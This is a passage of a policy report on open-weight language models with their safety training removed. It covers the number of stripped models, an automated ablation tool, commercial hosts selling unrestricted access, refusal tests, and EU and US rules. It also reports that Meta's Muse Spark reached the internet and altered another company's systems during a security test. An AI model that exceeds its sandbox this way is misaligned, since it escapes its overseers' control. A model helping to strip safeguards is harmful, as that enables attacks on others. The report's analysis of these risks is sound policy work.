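Other counts are of a similar size. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj that covered 8,608 stripped models and another by Lin and colleagues that identified 11,000. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). NPR gives a figure of over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Counts based on labels depend on how uploaders describe their models, and they can include repackaged copies. None of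 these figures is exact, but all are far too high for removal to be rare.

At least 1,055 accounts had published an original stripped model. Most (61%) published only one, while 22 accounts produced 31% of the total. Western models, mainly Meta's Llama, were the base for 57% of the repositories, and Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, were the base for 38%. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of the prolific publishers still worked mainly on Western models, so 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability.

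Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the entries, more than any other size range. These models run on a good home computer, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that they contain less knowledge about hazardous subjects than larger models do. Thousands of them may therefore add less danger than a handful of very large ones.

### The effect of an automated tool

Until late 2025, someone who wanted to ablate a model had to know how to load its weights, find the refusal direction and edit the weights with a program. In November 2025 people began using a free tool by the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that does all of this with a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October and 132 in November, 55.5% of that month's new stripped models. The tool's share was 54% in the first quarter of 2026.

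Total output also rose, from about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had ever published one grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. Among the tool's users, 48.7% stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

The tool probably does not account for the whole increase. If it produced 54% of the 338 models a month, people were making about 155 a month in other ways, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, because 21% of the originals carry no information about how their makers removed the refusals. The earlier figure is also an average over 22 months, so it doesn't show whether the number was already growing before November. Still, the tool went from producing no models to producing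 more than half of the supply within a month, and convenience is the only obvious explanation.

In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), an article from the *Financial Times*, Weidmann put the total higher, at more than 3,500 models and 13 million downloads by May 2026. The census figures imply only about 820 original models made with the tool by early March. Three more months of growth would not close the gap, so he probably included repackaged copies, unless 10a Labs missed a great many models.

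### From release to stripped copy

According to Volkov, within 20 days of Llama 3 70B's release in 2024, someone had published a high-quality version with its safety training removed. Weidmann told the *Financial Times* that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release in 2026.

GLM-5.3 is a more important case because of its ability to attack software. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the model built a complete working attack on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded in 56. Z.ai knew the model was strong in this area. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly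 as good at hacking* (2026).

Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates the release of the weights to 28 August, while noze's *GLM-5.3* dates it to 25 August. On 31 August, less than a week after either date, a company in California began selling access to a version with the safety training removed.

These cases all attracted attention, so they do not show how long a typical model's safety training lasts before someone publishes a version without it. The more capable and popular a model is, though, the more people have a reason to be the first to publish a stripped version. Z.ai's delay gave it time to improve the safeguards, but they did not delay the stripped version for long.

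### One removal serves every later user

A stripped model is a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing. If removing a model's refusals costs $R$ and $N$ people use the result, then each user's share of the cost is

$$\frac{R}{N}$$

which approaches zero as $N$ grows. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. This is a blogger's figure, and it is far above the few dollars that Volkov spent on the much smaller Llama 3 70B. But if 1,000 people use one stripped copy, even $1,200 comes to $1.20 each, and with 100,000 users it comes to about a cent. The same arithmetic applies to skilled labour. The $2,000 of work that a first removal might take is $2 each for 1,000 users, and none of them needs the skill.

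Raising the cost of removal keeps modified models from later users only if it deters everyone who might publish one. A defence that made removal a hundred times as expensive for GLM-5.3 would bring the cost to $120,000. That would be too expensive for most hobbyists, but a single company or well-funded group willing to pay it could publish the modified model for everyone else to use.

Sometimes the person sharing a modified model can upload only a small add-on file, like Volkov's, which anyone who has the original model can apply to it.

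Repackaging makes copies easier to use and harder to withdraw. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, but the number varied widely. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one publisher's 192 models, or more than nine per model. The remaining originals averaged about two copies each, and many may have had none.

Three accounts published 52% of the 8,164 modified copies, and the largest published 2,905. That account takes requests from the public, partly automates its process and describes itself as a team. The owner of one of the other two says they belong to the same team, so the supply of copies is even more concentrated than the number of accounts suggests.

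Later users still need hardware to run the model, and that cost does not fall as more people download it. GLM-5.3 with its safety training removed is no easier to run than the original, which Cornelißen says needs at least 217 gigabytes, far beyond a normal home computer.

### Companies that sell access

A hosting company can also remove the hardware obstacle. On 31 August, Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up founded in 2025, launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The company used ablation to do this, according to Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, and promotes the model for offensive cybersecurity work that other models refuse. The company says the edit left the model's other abilities unchanged. That may be true of its performance on standard tests, but Fafuła found in an experiment that ablation can also change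 a model's judgement on questions it never refused.

On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, Abliteration markets its service to security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors, and advertises that it keeps no customer data by default. A host could screen requests and keep logs, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so the use of stripped models could still be controlled on a hosted service. Abliteration told Wright that it does set some limits, and that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. But the host chooses the limits, and a company that advertises its models as unrestricted has little reason to set many.

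Buyers have other options if one seller closes. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers stripped versions of GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model through several hosting companies and switches automatically between them. Venice.ai, which also sells access to mainstream models, commissioned its own stripped version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Volunteers then made 73 repackaged copies of it, which are available for free alongside hobbyists' models. 10a Labs lists one of Venice's unrestricted models at $0.20 per million input tokens.

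Chris McGuire, who studies technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that American companies could sell such access without regulation. Wright notes that no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face does not ban models merely because their safety training has been removed. Its rules, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, restrict content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that answers every request could help users do these things, but its maker can say they did not design it for that purpose.

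In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a copy of GLM-5.3 that had its safety training removed and was named for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 without safety training to anyone who accepted certain conditions. A different uploader's version also remained online, even though it was described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others. Apparently, the first uploader could satisfy the rules as Hugging Face enforced them by choosing a less explicit name.

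Even consistent removals would not delete copies already saved elsewhere. One of the three large repackaging accounts, which held 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says these models persist as copies elsewhere. That is likely for popular models, but because of the timing, 10a Labs did not measure how many survived.

Under pressure from payment companies, the hosting site Civitai banned image-generation models that depict real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* describes how users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. They had time to do this because Civitai had announced the ban in advance. A sudden removal might work better, particularly for large language models, because few people keep a spare copy of a file of several hundred gigabytes.

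### Whether the published copies comply

A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse harmful requests. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorists' use of technology, included two published stripped models in a pilot test in 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had listed. The testers made each request once, without a jailbreak or a follow-up, and varied the stated purpose between harmful, neutral and benign.

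The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of the answers were full refusals. Another 15% gave the content after a warning, and a search for refusal phrases could easily count these as refusals. Changing only the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, so a person willing to lie could get many answers without a stripped model.

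The test was small, with about 90 answers from each model if the answers were evenly divided, and two stripped models chosen as a worst case can't represent thousands of others. In Sokhansanj's larger survey, stripped models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Quality evidently varies, as it did among the public copies Young tested, but a user who finds that one copy still refuses can download another.

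A model can also comply with a request but answer it inaccurately. The organisation judged that around a third of answers gave real help beyond what a competent person could find through web searches. This figure covers all 27 models, so it doesn't show how much of that help came from removing refusals.

### Applications and users

Models made with Weidmann's tool were downloaded 13 million times in about six months, or roughly 2 million times a month, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone gets more than 3 million downloads a month. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use stripped models. One person may download many versions, and an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly, but a single download can also supply a chatbot with many users. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mentioned a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use a stripped model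 without installing anything.

10a Labs studied use more directly by searching GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It identified 1,643 applications, from 44,705 candidates, that included, recommended or defaulted to a stripped model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. It classified 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

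"Malicious" here covers software for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and content that exploits the absence of refusals. Authorised security testers also need hacking software, so the label doesn't show that a quarter of the developers are criminals. Publishing an application also doesn't mean that anyone uses it. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Criminals may also prefer to keep effective tools private.

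New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before Weidmann's tool appeared, so a larger supply of stripped models can't have started it. It coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program and model library that lets people download and run a model with one command. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. The timing suggests that use depends more on how easy the models are to run than on how many stripped versions are available, although it may be a coincidence.

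Direct evidence about users is anecdotal, because people can run these models on their own machines without any provider seeing the requests. NPR describes X users who claimed to have made pornography with stripped models, a person in a chat room supporting the Islamic State who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls. Nobody confirmed the first two claims. NPR's interviewees also mentioned legitimate uses, including security research and simulations of terrorist attacks for the police. Weidmann compares a stripped model to a search engine, which criminals can also use.

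Investigators have rarely traced serious harm to a stripped model. In June 2026, a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that many of the AI-written attacks and malware found in the wild were not very good. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports, from an analysis by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no account or log linking the model to the attack.

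Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, but that count covers AI tools in general. To show that removing refusals mattered, an investigator would need to establish that the attacker used a modified model and that the original would have refused. The second point would be hard to prove for GLM-5.3, because Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past the original's safeguards.

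## Whether safety training counts as a barrier after release

When a developer considers publishing a model's weights, it has to decide how much protection to expect from the model's refusals. Some researchers argue that it should expect none, and should judge the release as if the model would answer every request. Their argument has four premises:

- Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
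- The model keeps its abilities without them.
- Nobody can recall the copies after release.
- The people likely to do the most harm will remove the refusals, or find a copy from someone who already has.

### How well the premises hold

The premise with the strongest evidence is that refusals are cheap to remove. Volkov removed most of them from a 70-billion-parameter model for a few dollars, and the one published estimate for the much larger GLM-5.3 is about $1,200. A reliable defence would make this premise false, but so far testers have found a cheap way past nearly every defence they have examined. The premise covers only refusals. Keeping hazardous material out of the pretraining data should still count in a developer's favour, because removing refusals does not put the material back.

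Removing safety training also leaves most of a model's abilities intact, but it doesn't add new ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese model without refusals how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This is good evidence that the refusals were gone, but a virologist would have to judge whether the answer was useful. Judging a model as if it had no refusals therefore means testing what it can do without them, rather than assuming the worst.

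It is also true that nobody can recall every copy, although a hosting site can make a model harder to find.

The premise about who will remove the refusals is the hardest to test, because it concerns people rather than models. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a new model. The refusals deter 900 of them, and the other 100 find a copy with the refusals removed. If each person would have sent the same number of abusive messages, the refusals prevent 90% of the harm. But if the harm is an attack that needs only one skilled and persistent person, that person is probably among the 100, so the refusals probably don't prevent it.

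These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the argument is much stronger for rare, catastrophic misuse than for common, minor misuse. A developer can reasonably expect refusals to reduce harassment and still ignore those refusals when assessing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### What supporters of the argument ask for

After their experiment on Llama 2-Chat, Lermen and colleagues noted that Meta had described its safety training in detail without discussing the possibility that someone would undo it by fine-tuning. They recommended that developers assess this risk before deciding whether to release weights, but did not call for an end to open releases. They thought the models of 2023 had limited potential for misuse, and expected later ones to be far more dangerous in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have since largely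 confirmed the forecast about hacking.

Tech Against Terrorism, which tested 27 models for terrorist misuse in 2026, wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to try to remove the model's safeguards and publish the result before release. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, the organisation suggests that the developer might have to restrict or cancel the release. It still values open-weight models because they let hospitals, companies and small countries run AI on their own computers and under their own laws.

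It also wrote that it knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test. But OpenAI had published something close to one in 2025, when it reported that further training cut gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate to nearly zero. OpenAI tested only one removal method, reinforcement learning, and did not report the cost.

Testing with only one method can be badly misleading, as Young found with Gemma-4-31B. A developer would have to try several methods, including fine-tuning, and report the lowest refusal rate and the time and money needed to reach it. These tests would cost very little compared with training the model.

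### Comparing a release with what already exists

A common reply is that developers should compare a release with the world as it already is. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea in 2024. On their account, what matters is the marginal risk:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{risk with the release} - \text{risk without it}$$

If an attacker can get the same help from a search engine, a textbook or an older model whose safety training has been removed, one more model adds little danger. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not properly compared open-weight models with such alternatives, so the studies could not establish how much danger the models added.

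The US government took up the same question that year. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed by President Biden, led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration to ask the public about models with widely available weights. The agency asked about their benefits and risks and about possible policies, according to the response from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024). In July 2024 the agency recommended that the government monitor the evidence and not restrict the publication of weights for the time being.

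When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it relied on an assessment of marginal risk, meaning the risk the model would add beyond that of existing models. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. They concluded that the model might add slightly to the biological capability already available but did not significantly advance it.

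This reply doesn't depend on safety training. OpenAI measured the marginal risk on versions of gpt-oss that it had trained not to refuse, and on one biology test it also got around the refusals of the rival models. Someone can therefore accept that developers should ignore refusals when assessing risk and still conclude that a particular release is safe enough. The two sides mostly disagree about how much a model without safety training adds to what people can already do.

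Assessing marginal risk can hide a large total increase when many developers release models one after another. On the Chrome benchmark that the British and American institutes used, Kimi K3 scored 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published the month before. If five releases in a row each added 8 points, the total increase would be 40 points, yet every developer could truthfully report a modest increase over the best model available. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with those available on a fixed date.

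The comparison also reflects only the training methods and tools of 2025, which Wallace and colleagues used to test gpt-oss. Because the release is permanent, anyone who later finds a better way to draw out dangerous skills can apply it to the same weights, which OpenAI can no longer change.

Some evidence suggests that models offer more than a search engine does. Tech Against Terrorism used software to run web searches matching its test prompts, then compared the models' answers with what a competent person could have found in a similar time. For 15 of the 27 models, at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons went beyond the public information. However, four of the models were closed and the comparison was only with web searches, so the result doesn't measure what one more open-weight release adds.

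The added harm is much clearer for images. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Image generators differ from language models in many ways, but this case is a reason not to assume that only a few sophisticated attackers will use altered weights.

### Refusals as friction

Safety training that anyone can remove still stops people who never try to remove it. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model gets the model's refusals without doing any work, and those refusals also apply when customers' children use the chatbot. A person who asks for something dangerous on impulse may drop the idea when the model refuses. These benefits are a good reason for developers to keep training models to refuse.

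MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about government reviews. He argues that the possibility of removing a safeguard is no reason to leave it out. He is responding to some people's claim that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because criminals will use a version without them.

Safety training adds some friction after release, but that doesn't settle how much a regulator should rely on it. The friction has also fallen, because people can download a copy with the refusals already removed or pay a company for access to one. Most would-be users now only have to search for a copy, which takes far less effort than removing the refusals.

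Even unmodified models refuse harmful requests about some subjects more often than others. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, the models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with around two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning and autonomous operations. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will refuse every harmful request from a casual user.

### Closed models and their failures

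People who defend open releases often point out that closed models also fail to refuse harmful requests. MacCarthy notes that someone can weaken a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the provider's service, or can train a second model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. Skilled attackers often get past hosted safeguards too, so closed models are not a safe alternative.

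A provider or a government can do more about a closed model than an open-weight one after something has gone wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this unprecedented and warns that the government might abuse such a power. The controls could end public access because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. A similar order against the developer of an open-weight model would have left every existing copy working.

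A weaker open-weight model adds less risk than it seems to if a criminal can already get the same answer by tricking a strong closed model. It may still give the criminal privacy, because running a model at home leaves no record with a provider, and reliability, because they don't have to find a new trick whenever the provider blocks the old one.

### The protection that size gives

The largest open-weight models need so much memory that few individuals can run them at home. Removing a model's refusals does not change this, so memory remains an obstacle for someone acting alone.

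Tech Against Terrorism replies that size is a logistical problem, which a company can solve for everyone else by hosting a model with its safety training removed and selling access. At least one company did this with GLM-5.3 within a week of the model's release. Size is also not an obstacle for smaller but still capable models such as gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single rented chip.

If most people need a hosting company to use the largest models stripped of their safety training, governments could limit access through rules for those companies, at least in countries that enforce the rules.

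### Benefits to researchers and defenders

Open weights also have benefits that a developer should weigh against the risks. Much of what researchers know about refusals comes from experiments on published models. For example, Arditi and colleagues needed access to the models' activations to discover the refusal direction. Lermen and colleagues also acknowledge that some safety research is possible only with public weights.

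People who defend computer systems also use open-weight models. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected defenders, in a programme called Glasswing. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. Defenders whom Anthropic had not selected could have used the same approach. However, the R Street Institute opposes restrictions on open models, and the firms were searching software that others had already examined with Mythos, which may have made the flaws easier to find.

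Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The article also notes how much money is at stake in the debate. Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run them. Dario Amodei, who urges more caution, runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

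These benefits affect whether a release is worth its risks, but they do not make safety training harder to remove. A developer could assume that the safety training will give no protection and still decide that the release is worthwhile. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes that the law hold open models to the same standards as closed ones, with a special protection for research. That would preserve much of the scientific benefit without exempting open models from risk assessment.

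### Training costs as a restraint

A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which limits how many organisations can create one. This cost stops being a safeguard once the developer publishes the weights, because other people can then use the model without paying it. They pay only for a chip, or for access to someone else's, plus perhaps a few dollars to remove the refusals.

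The cost of training gives the public some protection before a model is released but almost none afterwards. Before release, a government that wants to influence who can have the model has to deal with only the few companies that decide whether to release it, but a week later it would have to deal with everyone who had downloaded a copy.

Protection before release also depends on every developer that has a similarly capable model. If four out of five such developers keep their weights private, the fifth can still make that level of ability available to everyone. The leading open-weight models come from several countries, and the strongest recent ones come from Chinese companies. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the popularity of these Chinese models as evidence that safeguards can achieve little when they depend on the developer's control.

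### The months between closed and open models

Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones, and some people see this gap as time to prepare. In October 2026, the top eight models on a ranking by the company Artificial Analysis were all closed, according to *MIT Technology Review*. On cyberattack tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only 4 to 7 months behind.

A delay of a few months can be useful for software. If defenders use a closed model to find a flaw in a web browser and users install the fix, an open-weight model that appears later cannot be used to exploit the flaw there. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a clearing house to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also asks agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community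 banks and local utilities get access to AI tools for defence.

This works only if organisations install corrections before an open-weight model catches up. If that model takes five months, a hospital that installs a correction in three months is safe from that flaw, while one that takes eight is exposed for three months. Many organisations are slow to update old equipment, and criminals need to find only the ones that have not updated.

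Other dangers have no equivalent of a software update. A country would struggle to develop, test and manufacture a new vaccine within a few months, so advance warning that open-weight models will soon have some biological skill would protect it much less. The country could still use the time for smaller measures, such as stricter checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

The interval may also be shorter than it looks, because the comparisons behind it mostly test one model at a time. Vidoc and Aisle combined several older models and caught up with Mythos on some tasks in weeks. If results like theirs hold up, attackers may already have much of the ability before the next open-weight release. That would leave defenders less time, but it would also reduce the marginal risk of that release.

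Finally, defenders can use the interval only if someone tells them what is coming. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do in April 2026, almost five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. If the company had said nothing, the interval would have been just as long, but most defenders would have had no reason to hurry.

### What developers test before release

Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year before. These frameworks set out the tests a company will run and the safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. They usually cover a model as the company intends to offer it, but for an open-weight model, the version that matters most may be one that someone else makes by modifying it after release.

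OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its thresholds by ability. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices enough help to create a known biological threat. Such a threshold works well for open weights if the company tests a version without refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss. They criticise earlier reports on open-weight releases, citing those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the released model refuses, which is the property a user can most easily change.

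A framework that lets a company release a dangerous model once it has added enough safeguards is harder to apply to open-weight models. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that some of their new models might help people make biological weapons. They released the models with stronger protections, including tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. Those protections all depend on the company keeping the model on its own computers. A developer planning to release the weights of a model with the same ability would have to remove the ability, prove that its safeguards resist tampering, or keep the weights private.

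Developers of open-weight models have mostly responded to such concerns with more safety training. Z.ai, for example, delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls. It would have learned more about what it was about to release by spending those two weeks testing a copy with the safety training removed.

### How European rules treat removal

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a model available for download counts as being on the European market. In principle, a person who changes someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the test is whether the modification significantly changes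 the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Removing refusals could plausibly meet that description, since it makes a dangerous model more dangerous. But in practice the Commission uses computing power as its measure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

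Removing safety training never comes close to this limit. The table compares the limit with the GPU-hours that three kinds of attack would use, treating GPU-hours as a rough measure of computing.

| Modification | GPU-hours used | One-third limit (GPU-hours) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from Llama 3 70B | 0.75 | 2.1 million | About 1 in 2.8 million |
| Removing refusals from DeepSeek-V3 (extrapolated) | 7 | 929,000 | About 1 in 130,000 |
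| Spending $1 million on gpt-oss-120b | 500,000 | 700,000 | 71% |

Wallace and colleagues assumed that a well-funded attacker would have at least $1 million for computing. At $2 per GPU-hour, an attacker could spend $1 million on making gpt-oss-120b more dangerous and still use less computing than the amount at which the Commission would normally treat them as a provider.

Even a modifier who exceeded the limit would, according to the Commission, have to document only the changes and the new training data. The Commission sensibly set a high limit to spare the many companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but the amount of computation a modification uses is a poor measure of how much danger it adds. A hospital that trains a model on a large collection of patient notes may use thousands of times as much computation as someone who removes the model's refusals.

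The guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment. A regulator could therefore argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of how much computing it takes. Enforcing that view against anonymous hobbyists would be difficult.

The duties of the original developer are more important. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk have to carry out adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, though developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Protection against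 theft has little purpose once a developer has published the weights. The duty to assess risks from a model's use is more relevant, because an assessment would be incomplete if it ignored a change anyone can make for a few dollars.

These duties apply automatically only to the largest models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 70B is below this threshold, at $6.3 \times 10^{24}$. The pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes to about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$, just under the threshold, but later training also counts. Kimi K3 would exceed it after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, so it is almost certainly above. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities match those of the most advanced ones, and the developer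 of a model above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified as having systemic risk.

### The American review

President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most capable models, under which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it may not be read as authorising a licensing requirement. It does not mention open weights and has no provision on removing safeguards. It does direct the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which would cover someone who did so with a stripped model.

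The government finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

Press reports agree that the US frontier model review excludes open-weight models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the reported definition covers closed-source models that are state of the art and present a risk to national security, but does not clearly define those terms. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as applying to open-weight models made by American companies, whereas MacCarthy takes it to include Chinese ones too. The exemption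 may change, as officials told technology companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to add open-weight models to the review (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

The exemption is odd because the government does not routinely examine open-weight models before release, when a review is the last chance to act. It can examine closed models in advance, even though their developers could still correct or withdraw them later. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 was closed, and during a security test it reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, so that version would apparently not go through the review.

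Export controls have had a similar gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the export of certain model weights, but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, they did not apply to published weights. The government withdrew the rule later that year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects a replacement, and considers any model designated under the new review to be a strong candidate for export controls. If a replacement also exempted published weights, a developer could avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights, the only form of release that nobody can reverse.

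Congress may replace the voluntary review with a law. The Center for American Progress names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. It suggests that Congress may have to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict AI models, and it wants public disclosure and court review of any restriction, including one on an open-weight model. Such a power would be useful for open weights only before publication. MacCarthy urges Congress to name open-weight models explicitly in any mandatory review. A law that required approval before publication could also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

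### Rules for hosts and platforms

If a model fails a review, someone has to keep it out of circulation. Critics of restrictions say this is impossible because weights spread around the world within minutes, so a national ban would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that all of these companies are subject to American law.

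He compares such a ban with laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which reduce the supply without ending it. The comparison with guns is weak, because nobody can copy a gun for free. The other two are closer, since both concern files that people can copy endlessly. Those laws have made the material harder to find and riskier to host, but persistent searchers still obtain it. A ban on a dangerous model would probably have the same effect, so it would hinder casual users more than a determined group.

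Tech Against Terrorism proposes that hosting companies check customers who run models stripped of their safety training on a large scale. These checks would work better for large models than for small ones. Someone who wants to use a stripped copy of Kimi K3 has to rent a cluster or buy access from a host, but a person can keep an 8-billion-parameter model on a memory stick and run it at home, where no platform is involved after the first download. The checks would be easiest for companies that sell access to particular models, because they know which models they offer. A company that only rents out chips may not know what its customers run.

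Hosts outside the United States are harder to reach. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, whose police already work with American police against online fraud and networks that distribute child sexual abuse material. He also proposes that the United States allow models into its market only if they comply with its safety rules, whether they are open or closed, foreign or domestic. That would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to test their models before publishing them, but it would not affect developers that don't need American customers.
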